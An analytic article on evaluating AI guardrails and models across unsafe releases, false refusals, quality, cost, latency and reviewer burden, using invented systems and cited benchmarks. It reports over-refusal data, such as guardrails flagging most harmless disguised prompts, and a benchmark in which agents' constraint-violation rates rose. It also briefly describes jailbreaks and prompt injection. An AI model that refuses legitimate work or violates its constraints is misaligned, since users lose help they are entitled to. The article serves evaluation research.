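# Evaluating AI systems on quality, unsafe release, false refusal, cost and latency together

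## The measures, and a worked table of five systems

Most AI systems that answer or act on requests from the public have to refuse some of them. Developers train the model itself to refuse, and they add guardrails, which are separate filters or models that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. The combined system can release something harmful, refuse a legitimate request, answer wrongly, cost too much, answer too late, or depend on people to catch its errors.

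A developer can usually improve one of these measures by letting another get worse, so an evaluation that reports only one is easy to do well on. Some evaluators therefore combine all the measures into one score, while others report them side by side. Others set limits first and rank only the systems that meet them, or put a price on each kind of error and add up the total. All four approaches start from the same raw measures, but published definitions of those measures differ more than their shared names suggest.

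### Two opposite errors

A request is either harmful or legitimate, and the system either refuses it or releases an answer (or carries out an action). Two of the four possible outcomes are errors. The counts here are for an invented system, B, which receives 10,000 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones.

| | Released | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (100) | 2 unsafe releases | 98 correct refusals |
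| Legitimate request (10,000) | 9,500 answered | 500 false refusals |

Making a model more cautious often reduces unsafe releases but increases false refusals. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that, on cyber-related coding tests, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. If only the result for malicious requests were published, the change would look like plain progress.

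A system that refuses everything never releases a wrong answer but is of no use to anyone, as *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. At least one real product comes close to this on one kind of request. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 guardrails and general-purpose models acting as guardrails, partly on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a system's defences. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, catching 95.3% of the jailbreaks, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests disguised in the same way. A ranking by detection alone would still put it first. The product would not block four-fifths of a real service's users, because ordinary traffic contains few such requests.

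### Numerators and denominators

Each error rate has its own denominator, and neither is the total of 10,100 requests. The last column calculates the measures for system B, assuming that 90% of its answers to legitimate requests are correct.

| Measure | Formula | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe release rate | harmful requests for which harmful output or action got through ÷ all harmful requests | 2 ÷ 100 = 2% |
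| False refusal rate | legitimate requests refused or blocked ÷ all legitimate requests | 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5% |
| Quality | legitimate requests that end in a correct, useful answer ÷ all legitimate requests | 8,550 ÷ 10,000 = 85.5% |
| Coverage | requests the system answers itself ÷ all requests | 9,502 ÷ 10,100 = 94.1% |
| Prevalence | harmful requests ÷ all requests | 100 ÷ 10,100 = 1.0% |
| Cost per right answer | total cost ÷ correct, useful answers | $121.20 ÷ 8,550 = $0.014 |
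| Tail latency | the wait that only the slowest 5% (or 1%) of requests exceed | 4 s (6 s) |

Guardrail researchers call the false refusal rate the false-positive rate, and chatbot researchers call it over-refusal. A guardrail's detection rate, or true-positive rate, is 100% minus the unsafe release rate if nothing else in the system stops what the guardrail misses.

Papers differ in how they count replies that fit neither column. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) computes the two error rates much as above, and keeps ambiguous replies in the denominator while counting them as neither error. Waibl and colleagues instead exclude responses that contain no verdict, and they count a block by the model's provider as a verdict of "harmful". Both rules are defensible, but they can give different miss rates. If a guardrail returns no verdict on 50 of 100 harmful prompts and misses two of the other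 50, its miss rate is 2% under the first rule and 4% under the second.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, divides its refusal rate by all records, but divides its proxy for over-refusal only by records with a settled label of safe or unsafe. It also reports a false-positive rate for automated judges, the models that grade other models' answers. This rate counts safe responses to risky questions that a judge wrongly marks unsafe. It covers no legitimate requests, and the paper warns against reading it as an over-refusal rate.

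Operators of live systems know how many requests the guardrail blocked, but not how many it should have blocked. B blocks 598 of 10,100 requests, a block rate of 5.9%. Operators can't tell from this rate that 98 of the blocks were right and 500 were wrong. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents in production, says of its own monitoring that allow and block rates help to find cases worth investigating, but that measuring an error rate requires examples with known correct labels.

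Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Simple evaluations search the reply for stock phrases of apology. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared that method with judged outcomes and found that it can overcount or undercount refusals. For GPT-5 mini, the phrase search gave a refusal rate of 32.8% where judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, it gave 7.0% where judges found 11.5%, because that model declines in conversational language that the search misses.

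The same paper separates three layers that a single refusal rate combines: a filter on the request, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished output. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult but harmless prompts, the provider's input filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly three-quarters of what looks like the model's over-refusal. The false refusal rate rightly includes all three layers, since the user is turned away in each case, but a developer who wants to lower the rate needs to know how much each layer contributes.

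Partial answers also need a scoring rule. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* counts a disclaimer followed by the dangerous instructions as compliance, and an on-topic reply with the dangerous specifics removed as a refusal. This seems right, since the harm depends on what the model outputs. For harmless prompts, the conventions conflict. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses two test sets, FalseReject and XSTest. A safe partial answer counts as a success on FalseReject, but a partial refusal counts as an error on XSTest, so a model that habitually gives partial answers would score well on the first and badly on the second.

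Quality is measured over all legitimate requests, so refused and timed-out requests count as failures. B answers 9,500 of 10,000 legitimate requests and gets 8,550 of them right. Its developer could truthfully claim 90% by counting only answered requests, but the figure is 85.5% when the 500 unanswered ones are included. The AI Research Center's *Reporting Cost, Latency, and Failure Together* calls the general fault "denominator drift", where cost covers every call including retries, latency covers only the requests that returned something, and quality covers only the replies that a grader could parse, so the three published figures describe different populations.

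Yu and colleagues handle the same problem by pairing coverage with what they call selective risk, the error rate among the requests the system answered. Neither measure means much without the other. In their example, a system releases 6,000 answers to 10,000 requests and 30 are wrong, so its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 0.5%.

### Operating points

Many guardrails produce a score and block when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. The threshold determines the unsafe release rate and the false refusal rate, and the threshold together with these two rates is called the operating point. System B has an unsafe release rate of 2% and a false refusal rate of 5%. A more lenient system with rates of 8% and 1% could be the same guardrail with a higher threshold.

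A guardrail's error rates can change even if its threshold stays fixed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies what happens to probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, when a developer updates the model but not the probe or its threshold. It counts a guardrail as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubles ("fails closed") or falls to half or less ("fails open"). An operating point therefore applies only to the system and requests it was measured on, and it needs measuring again after an update.

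### Five invented systems

The five systems below and their figures are invented. Each system receives the same 10,000 legitimate and 100 harmful requests. A refuses everything. B is strict and C is lenient. D is C plus human reviewers, who look at 300 cases at $1 each. E matches B except that it lets through eight harmful outputs instead of two. B, C, D and E are each correct on 90% of the legitimate requests they answer.

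| System | Unsafe releases (of 100) | False refusals (of 10,000) | Right answers | Cost per request | Cost per right answer | 95th percentile wait | 99th percentile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, refuses everything | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | $0.001 | infinite | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| B, strict | 2 | 500 | 8,550 | $0.012 | $0.014 | 4 s | 6 s |
| C, lenient | 8 | 100 | 8,910 | $0.010 | $0.011 | 2 s | 3 s |
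| D, C plus reviewers | 2 | 100 | 8,910 | $0.040 | $0.045 | 2 s | 40 min |
| E, like B but leakier | 8 | 500 | 8,550 | $0.012 | $0.014 | 4 s | 6 s |

The example treats the counts as exact. In a real test with only 100 harmful requests, two equally good systems would differ by as much as two versus eight about one time in ten.

The cost per right answer is the total cost of all 10,100 requests divided by the number of right answers. The total includes harmful requests because they also cost money to process. B costs $121.20 and produces 8,550 right answers, or about $0.014 each. C costs $101 and produces 8,910, or about $0.011 each. D costs the same $101 plus $300 for reviewers, who handle 3% of the requests. Its total of $401 for 8,910 right answers comes to about $0.045 each, and the reviewers account for three-quarters of that.

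*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) formalises this measure for language models by dividing the expected cost of one attempt at a problem by the probability that the attempt succeeds. With a success rate of 50%, a user needs two attempts on average, so a right answer costs twice the price of an attempt. With a success rate of zero, the cost is infinite, which is why A is the most expensive system per right answer even though it is the cheapest per request by a factor of ten. The derivation assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful for refusals because a guardrail that blocks a question will probably block the identical question again. Dividing total spending by total right answers, as in the table, avoids this assumption.

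The AI Research Center's version, cost per acceptable completion, is stricter. An answer counts only if it also arrives within the time limit and avoids every failure the institution has declared disqualifying. Suppose D's users can wait ten minutes at most. D's reviewers stop six harmful outputs and approve the other 294 cases. About 265 of those (90%) contain right answers, which no longer count because they arrive too late. D's cost per acceptable completion rises from $0.045 to about $0.046. The average changes little, but the whole effect falls on users who waited 40 minutes for answers they could no longer use.

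### Where a slow path hides

D has the same 95th percentile wait as C, 2 seconds, although 300 of its users wait for a person. The slowest 5% of 10,100 requests is 505 requests. All 300 reviewed cases fall within that group, so the request that marks the 95th percentile is one that no person looked at. (Strictly, D's figure would be somewhere between C's 2 and 3 seconds, but the example ignores this.) The slowest 1% is 101 requests, all of them reviewed cases, so the 40-minute wait appears at the 99th percentile. In general, a slow path shows up in a percentile only if more requests take that path than lie above the percentile.

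*Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes a system that called in a language model as a second reviewer on 31.1% of 12,439 cases. Its 95th-percentile latency rose from 218 milliseconds to 22.75 seconds. Had it called the reviewer on only 3% of cases, as D does, the 95th percentile would have barely moved, because fewer than 5% of cases would have been slowed. Whether a system is fast enough can also depend on whether the target applies to the 90th or the 99th percentile. For *Persona Guardrail*, running on one chip, the 90th stayed under the 100-millisecond target at every load tested, while the 99th crossed it at 30 requests per second.

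D's delay does show up in the mean. If each reviewed case takes 40 minutes, the reviews add about 71 seconds to the average wait. No user's wait grows by 71 seconds, but the increase would at least prompt someone to investigate.

System A is the fastest of the five, but its 0.2 seconds is the time it takes to refuse a request. The AI Research Center recommends reporting latency separately for acceptable and failed requests, because quick failures otherwise make the whole system look responsive.

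### Operator burden

Operator burden is the human work a system needs to reach its reported results, including the cases people review, the time they spend and the alarms they handle. A dollar figure captures only part of it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines supervisory load as the number of outputs people must review in a period multiplied by the reviewer time for each, and compares it with the reviewer time available. If D's reviewers earn $30 an hour, $1 per case pays for two minutes of review, so 300 cases take ten hours for every 10,100 requests. Doubling the traffic would raise this to twenty hours, even if the available reviewer time stayed the same.

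The work takes only two minutes, so most of the 40-minute wait would be queueing. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this as congestion, where every extra minute a reviewer spends on one AI output delays the tasks behind it. The effect is small when reviewers have time to spare but large when they don't. D's 40 minutes therefore depends on the staffing level as much as on the system.

D has lower error rates than C only because of these people, and readers of a table without a column for them would credit the software. Yu and colleagues observe that a cautious controller can look reliable just by escalating almost every case to a stronger model or a person. Coverage, the share of requests a system answers itself, at least partly reveals this. It is 98.1% for C and 95.1% for D. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding whether an organisation can deploy an agent on a given workflow, therefore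 assesses the human and the AI as one system and treats oversight burden and operating cost as results alongside reliability.

### Dominated systems and the frontier

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. B dominates E because the two differ only in unsafe releases, and B has fewer. C also dominates E because it has the same eight unsafe releases and does better on everything else. A buyer therefore has no reason to pick E, however they weigh these axes.

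The frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of systems that no other system dominates. Here it contains A, B, C and D. A is on the frontier because it has the fewest unsafe releases, the lowest cost per request and the shortest wait, but being on the frontier doesn't prove that a system is good. Waibl and colleagues use the term "deployable frontier" for Pareto-optimal systems whose trade-off would be viable at scale, and A would not qualify. Choosing among B, C and D requires a judgement about how much each axis matters.

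Dominance also depends on which axes are compared. If only the two error rates are included, D dominates B, C and E, because its cost and 40-minute waits no longer count. Claims limited to these two axes are common. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals. This claim is meaningful because it rules out improving one by worsening the other, but it covers only those two axes.

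### Prevalence

The unsafe release rate and the false refusal rate each use only one row of the two-by-two table, so neither changes when harmful requests become more or less common, as long as the kinds of requests within each row stay the same. Any score that pools the two rows does change. *Light Alignment* reports a pooled error score for XSTest, weighting the two error rates in proportion to the benchmark's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. With these weights, B has a lower error score (3.7%) than C (4.1%).

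In the invented traffic, about 1% of requests are harmful, and the ranking reverses. B makes 502 errors in 10,100 requests (5.0%), C makes 108 (1.1%) and D makes 102 (1.0%). A system that refused nothing would make 100 errors, all unsafe releases, which is fewer than any of the five systems.

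## The case for one headline number

The general argument for a single number is better than the example of a pooled error score suggests. A pooled error score is a poor measure when harmful requests are rare, but it is only one kind of single number.

Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineering teams, recommends choosing one measure, usually within a week of starting a new project. In his example, one cat classifier has a precision of 95% (the share of the pictures it labels as cats that are cats) and a recall of 90% (the share of all the cats that it finds). Another has 98% precision and 85% recall. Neither is clearly better on these two figures, so a team doesn't know which to develop further. The F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, is 92.4% for the first and 91.0% for the second, so the team can choose the first. Ng's main reason for using one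 measure is speed. Teams try dozens of ideas, and much of their progress comes from adding up gains of a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice by playing with the product for a few hours.

A single measure also limits what a vendor can claim, if somebody chooses it before the results are in. In the table of five systems, the vendors of A, C and D can each advertise first place in some column. B's vendor could truthfully advertise the fewest unsafe releases "of any system that answers questions", although D ties with B. If the buyer had announced beforehand that only right answers would count, most of these claims would be irrelevant.

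Ng expects teams to replace a measure that picks the wrong system. For example, if the more accurate of two cat classifiers occasionally let a pornographic picture through, he would switch to a measure that penalises this heavily. This is sensible for a team that will use the system it chooses, but a vendor who changes the measure after seeing the results is again picking one that flatters its own system.

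### Shared tasks

The historical evidence for single numbers comes mostly from competitions. By the mid-1980s, American funding agencies were wary of AI research because it often promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, responded by having a government standards institute prepare shared speech data and judging his speech-recognition programme by its results on that data. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, quotes Kenneth Church calling the scheme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Researchers initially objected to being tested twice a year, but they ended up testing themselves every hour. The Netflix Prize drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams between 2006 and 2009. Netflix withheld about three million film ratings, using half for a running leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner.

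It's hard to say how much of this success was due to the single number. Donoho (2017) calls the arrangement the common task framework, and his definition also requires public training data, enrolled competitors, and a referee who scores entries on test data the competitors can't see. The hidden test data probably did as much as the single score to keep competitors honest.

Nobody could improve a score on these tasks by declining to answer, either. A speech recogniser that outputs nothing gets every word wrong, and a Netflix entrant had to predict every missing rating. But declining to answer is the easiest way to get a perfect unsafe release rate. The record of shared tasks is therefore good evidence for headline numbers that count non-answers as failures, as quality does here, and much weaker evidence for using the unsafe release rate as a headline number.

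### When one harm outweighs the rest

The other argument for a single number is that some harms may be too serious to offset. If one released answer could help someone build a biological weapon, it's hard to say how many wrongful refusals of chemistry questions a system would have to avoid to make up for it. The rate of that harm should then decide how the system is judged.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies this reasoning to guardrails in general. It calls recall, the share of unsafe content a guardrail detects, the critical metric because missing harmful content "poses greater risk than false positives". The paper ranks 14 open-source guard models by recall on 79,331 text samples from four public datasets, 43,393 of them unsafe and 35,938 safe. Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters,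 came first at 84.0%, while GPT-OSS Safeguard, which is five times as large, caught 24.9%. Recall alone is therefore enough to show a buyer that a larger guard model does not always catch more unsafe content.

The paper doesn't rank the models by how many safe samples they flag, but the rates follow from its precision and recall figures. (Its chart of outcomes implies higher rates for most of the other models, though not for Qwen Guard.)

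| Guard model | Unsafe samples flagged | Safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 6.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| An invented guard that flags everything | 100% | 100% |

Qwen Guard appears twice because it has three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. Harsh and colleagues count "controversial" as unsafe, and report that counting it as safe would move the model from first place to tenth. Their choice follows from their premise about misses, and they disclose it, but it means that the winning margin comes from the choice of operating point. The tenth-place version is the more impressive one. It catches more unsafe samples than ShieldGemma and GPT-OSS Safeguard while flagging fewer safe ones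 than either, a combination that a ranking by recall can't show.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes a model that labels content under a policy the user supplies, so the model's low recall partly reflects the policies the testers wrote. The 46% probably also makes Qwen Guard look worse than it is. All the safe samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets with automated toxicity scores, and were counted as safe if they scored up to 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, only 7,479 of the 35,938 would count as safe, so nearly four-fifths are borderline. Ordinary requests would probably set off fewer false alarms.

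The same collection supplies 73% of the unsafe samples, so the headline recall mostly measures how well a model spots toxic language. On StrongREJECT, a set of prompts that ask for forbidden help, Qwen Guard caught 55% and ranked eleventh of the 14 models, while GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 83%. The stakes argument is most convincing for catastrophic harms, but few of the samples in this average involve such harms.

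My main disagreement would be with the step from "worse" to "the only thing that counts".

Harsh and colleagues argue that a miss is worse than a false alarm, but ranking by recall alone is right only if no number of false alarms is as bad as one miss. Qwen Guard catches about 2,900 more unsafe samples than Nemotron Safety and flags about 5,300 more safe ones. On this test set, Qwen Guard is the better choice if a miss is at least 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. With 100 legitimate requests for every harmful one and the same error rates, a miss would have to be about 220 times as bad.

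*CourtGuard* (2026) reports a softer measure, the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but weights recall twice as heavily. On the test set of Harsh and colleagues, the guard that flags everything would still get the highest F2, at 0.86 compared with 0.80 for Qwen Guard.

### Winning one column without a better system

Refusing everything is the simplest way to get a high safety score, and some benchmarks can't detect it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) scores 35 guard models on 19 groups of tests, seven of which contain no harmless examples. A guard that flags everything would score perfectly on those seven, and the paper acknowledges that they don't measure over-blocking. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, warns that a guardrail can also achieve high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. If it flags ten of 100 harmful requests and nothing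 else, its precision is 100% but it misses 90.

Leaving unanswered requests out of the count already raises B's quality from 85.5% to 90%, and its developer can go further. Suppose the developer adds a time limit that happens to cut off 500 of B's 950 wrong answers. Accuracy on answered requests rises to 95%, although no user has received an extra right answer. (Scoring every unanswered request as a failure has its own drawback, because it rewards guessing.)

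Quick failures lower average latency. If a system takes two seconds to answer each request and then starts refusing half of them after 0.2 seconds, its mean latency drops to 1.1 seconds, even though the requests it does answer still take two seconds.

Leaving reviewers out of the cost has a larger effect. D's cost falls from $0.040 per request to $0.010, the same as C's, while its count of unsafe releases stays at two, a result that depended on the reviewers. If the vendor also publishes only the 95th percentile wait, D appears to dominate B, C and E on the published columns.

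An average can also hide new failures after an update. Suppose an old version releases harmful output on 80 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the new version on 50, so the unsafe release rate falls from 8% to 5%. The new version may have fixed 50 of the old failures but added 20 on prompts that the old version handled safely. If those 20 all concern self-harm, the developer would want to know before releasing the new version.

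Finding them requires a paired check, which runs both versions on the same prompts and counts the changes in each direction. Han, Jung and Lee propose a protocol for this in *SURE*. The developer commits in advance to the test prompts, the automated judge that will label the answers and the rules it will follow. A statistical test on the paired results then leads to a verdict of release, block or escalate. The developer also fills in an audit card with the paired counts and the assumptions about the judge. The counts matter even with a good test, because a test that only checks whether fixes outnumber new failures would pass the update with 50 fixes and 20 new failures.

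Han and colleagues tried the protocol on ten pairs of models with 12 judge policies, and the test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Changing the statistical test made almost no difference, with agreement in 95 of 96 comparisons, but changing the judge mattered much more. Depending on the model pair, the update was blocked under anywhere from none to 11 of the 12 judges, so a developer could always have found one that allowed the release. Five people also labelled 300 cases without knowing the judges' labels, and agreed closely with each other. Comparison with their labels showed that some judge policies were stable but uninformative. In the extreme case, a judge that called every answer safe would be perfectly consistent but would never catch a new failure.

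A headline number doesn't always hide failures, though. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, compared successive models on matched combinations of a task and the software that runs the agent. Over four runs, Qwen3.8-27B had no failures on 310 combinations where its predecessor had failed, and the reverse happened on five. For Claude Opus 4.8 against 4.6, the counts were 227 and seven. An average would have described both updates fairly well. In other cases the average itself gets worse, and a headline number is enough to reveal the problem. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, and the violation rate rose in four families. Some of the nine changes were within sampling noise, and the paper relies only on the increases for Grok and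 GPT.

A paired check on harmful prompts still doesn't show how often a system wrongly flags safe ones. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found that a probe flagged safe prompts about 2.2 times as often after an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, even though the probe and its threshold were unchanged. Outsiders face a more basic obstacle, because they need to know which version they are testing. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers and found that none fully linked the version in a published safety evaluation to the version that users get.

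### The five systems, one column at a time

A does best on unsafe releases, cost per request and both waiting times. C and D tie on false refusals and right answers, and C has the lowest cost per right answer. B doesn't come first in any column.

B can still be the sensible choice, even though it doesn't rank first in any single column. Suppose a buyer will accept at most three unsafe releases per 100 harmful requests and needs 99% of requests finished within ten seconds. B is the only suitable system, because C and E exceed the limit on unsafe releases, D's reviewers take too long, and A doesn't answer any requests.

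### Where one number is enough

A buyer can choose between B and E on unsafe release rate alone, because they match on everything else. Evaluators can often create this situation deliberately. If they set two guardrails' thresholds so that each blocks 1% of the same set of legitimate requests, and cost and speed are similar, the guardrail that misses fewer harmful requests is the better filter at that setting.

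Ng makes the same allowance for a device that listens for a spoken wake word. He suggests minimising the number of times it fails to respond, subject to at most one false activation every 24 hours. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, highlights the best false-positive rates only among guardrails with a recall of at least 50%. That threshold excludes a filter that blocks nothing, but it is loose, because a guardrail that catches 51% of harmful content can still beat one that catches 90% by having a lower false-positive rate.

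Other axes may not matter to the decision. A company that processes documents overnight can ignore the difference between a two-second and a four-second response. A team comparing two drafts of a prompt on the same model may only need to know which gives more right answers, provided refusals and costs stay the same.

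## The case for publishing every axis and the frontier

Readers of a public benchmark run different products, so its publisher can't hold all but one measure fixed, as a team tuning its own product often can. A voice assistant needs a fast guardrail, for example, but speed matters little to a company that screens documents overnight. Some evaluators therefore report every axis separately, remove only the dominated systems (those that another system matches on every axis and beats on at least one), and leave the choice among the rest to the reader.

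Waibl and colleagues illustrate this with two guardrails that would rank next to each other on an accuracy leaderboard. One detects 95% of harmful prompts, costs a dollar per call and adds three seconds. The other detects 90%, costs a tenth of a cent and adds 100 milliseconds. At a million requests, the daily bill would be a million dollars for the first and a thousand for the second, though a low-traffic laboratory tool might still need the first.

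Evaluating AI systems on several measures at once is older than guardrail benchmarks. HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022), from Stanford University, measured 30 language models on accuracy and six other properties, including calibration, toxicity and efficiency. More recently, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has argued that a good guardrail benchmark must measure misses, false alarms, latency and cost together. It made the argument in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops guardrails.

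### Building and reading a frontier

The evaluator first gives every system the same requests under the same conditions. Otherwise, one system may have a lower false refusal rate only because it received easier prompts.

Next, the evaluator runs each system at several settings. A guardrail with an adjustable threshold has a curve of operating points, and the vendor's default is only one of them. In this invented example, the default is the strict setting for guardrail P and the middle setting for guardrail Q.

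| Setting | P: unsafe releases | P: false refusals | Q: unsafe releases | Q: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2% | 8% | 3% | 9% |
| Middle | 5% | 1.5% | 6% | 2% |
| Lenient | 12% | 0.5% | 13% | 1% |

The full curves show that P at its middle setting beats Q's default on both unsafe releases and false refusals. A buyer who compares only the defaults would miss this and appears to face a trade-off, because P has fewer unsafe releases (2% against 6%) and Q has fewer false refusals (2% against 8%).

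Third, the evaluator removes the dominated points. With two axes, the evaluator sorts the points from the lowest unsafe release rate to the highest, and keeps a point only if its false refusal rate is lower than that of every point already kept. Here this keeps all three of P's points and removes all of Q's. With more axes, the evaluator compares every pair of points.

The evaluator then adds an uncertainty interval to each rate and publishes the results for each prompt, so readers who care about only some of the prompts can recompute the frontier for those.

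A frontier is easiest to read as a list of exchange rates. In the table of five systems, moving from C to D costs $300 and prevents six unsafe releases, or $50 each. Moving from B to D costs about $280 and avoids 400 false refusals, or 70 cents each, with the same number of unsafe releases. Either move also makes 300 users wait about 40 minutes. The buyer has to decide whether preventing an unsafe release is worth $50, which depends on the harm it would do.

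### What BELLS-O measured

BELLS-O, first released in June 2026 and later revised, is the most detailed attempt to do this for guardrails. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers, some of them specialised guardrails and others general-purpose models asked for a verdict of harmful or harmless. It reports detection, false positives, latency and cost separately, whereas its predecessor, BELLS, had a single score. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) defends that score by arguing that detecting misuse is one general ability. Waibl and colleagues reject composites such as the one in CircleGuardBench, another guardrail benchmark, because a buyer with a latency budget can't tell from a composite which guardrail to pick.

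The benchmark has three tasks:

- Content moderation uses 1,400 plain requests, of which 1,100 are harmful (100 in each of 11 categories) and 300 harmless. A second set of 1,300 requests paired with answers tests filters on a model's output.
- Jailbreak detection uses 19,049 prompts from four datasets, of which 1,945 are harmless requests in the same kinds of disguise.
- Detection of prompt injection, where somebody plants instructions in the text a system processes, uses 2,228 prompts from two public datasets.

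In the first run, a small Mistral model scored highest on content moderation by a wide margin, at about 97%. The researchers were suspicious because they had generated some of the harmful prompts with another Mistral model. After they had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the winner's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A test can therefore be unfair even when every system gets the same prompts, if one system has an advantage on them.

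The researchers ran content moderation five times, and the results varied very little. The limited number of prompts creates much more uncertainty. Qwen3Guard 8B consistently caught 94.9% of harmful requests, but with 1,100 prompts the 95% interval is 93.4% to 96.1%.

Waibl and colleagues test whether leading systems differ with a paired test, which counts only the prompts on which two systems disagree. Qwen3Guard caught 40 harmful requests that the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b missed, and missed 23 that gpt-oss-120b caught. This difference was not significant, because the researchers made ten such comparisons among the top five systems and so required stronger evidence from each. PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral 3B both averaged 92.9%, but only PolyGuard-Qwen was significantly worse than Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was right on 34 of the 46 prompts where it disagreed with PolyGuard-Qwen, and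 on 46 of the 71 where it disagreed with Ministral.

### Different leaders for different tasks

The table shows the specialised guardrail and the general-purpose model with the highest detection rate on each task.

| Task | Specialised guardrail | Caught | False alarms | Latency | General-purpose model | Caught | False alarms | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
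| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard 8B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s |

On content moderation, the best systems of both types catch about the same share of harmful material, and specialised guardrails are about five times faster. (The first version of BELLS-O, with 28 systems, also called them about ten times cheaper, but the revision attributes cost more to how an operator serves the model. Cost had its own column, so a reader who cared only about detection could ignore the correction.)

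General-purpose models do better on jailbreaks, however. Lakera Guard still had the highest detection rate, but it raised too many false alarms to be usable for most purposes, and every other specialised detector flagged more than 25% of the harmless prompts on average. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors react more to how a request is disguised than to the request itself.

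Specialised detectors again did better on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false alarms, so it is a better choice than Lakera Guard for most buyers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to general-purpose models, because the researchers asked them to look for harmful content, not planted instructions. The best of these models also came close to the specialised detectors on one of the two datasets.

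Newer or larger models mostly flagged fewer harmless prompts as jailbreaks, rather than catching more jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models. The false-positive rate fell in five pairs, but in three of those five the detection rate fell too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for its predecessor, and caught a similar share of jailbreaks. Ministral 14B flagged 9.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 29.3% for the 3B version, but it caught only 68.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 74.4% for the 3B version.

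An operator could get the same pattern by making one guardrail more lenient. Some of these upgrades may therefore be little more than a change of operating point, but we can't tell from BELLS-O because it reports only one setting for nearly every system. The exception is Qwen3Guard, which would catch 82.3% of harmful requests instead of 94.9% if its "controversial" label were counted as safe. Lakera Guard ran only on its default policy, so the results don't show whether another policy would give a useful trade-off.

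The authors call the results a snapshot and list several limits. They tested no multi-turn conversations, agents or real traffic, and ran the jailbreak and injection tests only once. All the content-moderation prompts are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and the authors expect borderline ones to cause false alarms in both types of system.

Every general-purpose model also received the same short instruction, which favored some models over others. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.5% with that instruction and 84.5% with a longer one. GPT-5.2 did best with the short one, scoring 93.9%, against 86.1% and 89.8% with two longer versions. Tuning the instruction for each model would produce a different frontier, but vendors could then dispute how well the evaluator had tuned theirs.

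### Useless systems on the frontier

In the table of five systems, the frontier leaves out only E and keeps A, which refuses everything. Real benchmarks have similar cases. ShieldGemma 2B caught only 18.3% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O, but it was the fastest system in the timed test at 0.03 seconds, so it is on every frontier that includes latency. Lakera Guard is on the jailbreak frontier because no other system detects more. Its 81.9% figure is an average over three datasets, one of them made up of 836 versions of a single harmless sentence, but without that dataset it would still be about 75%.

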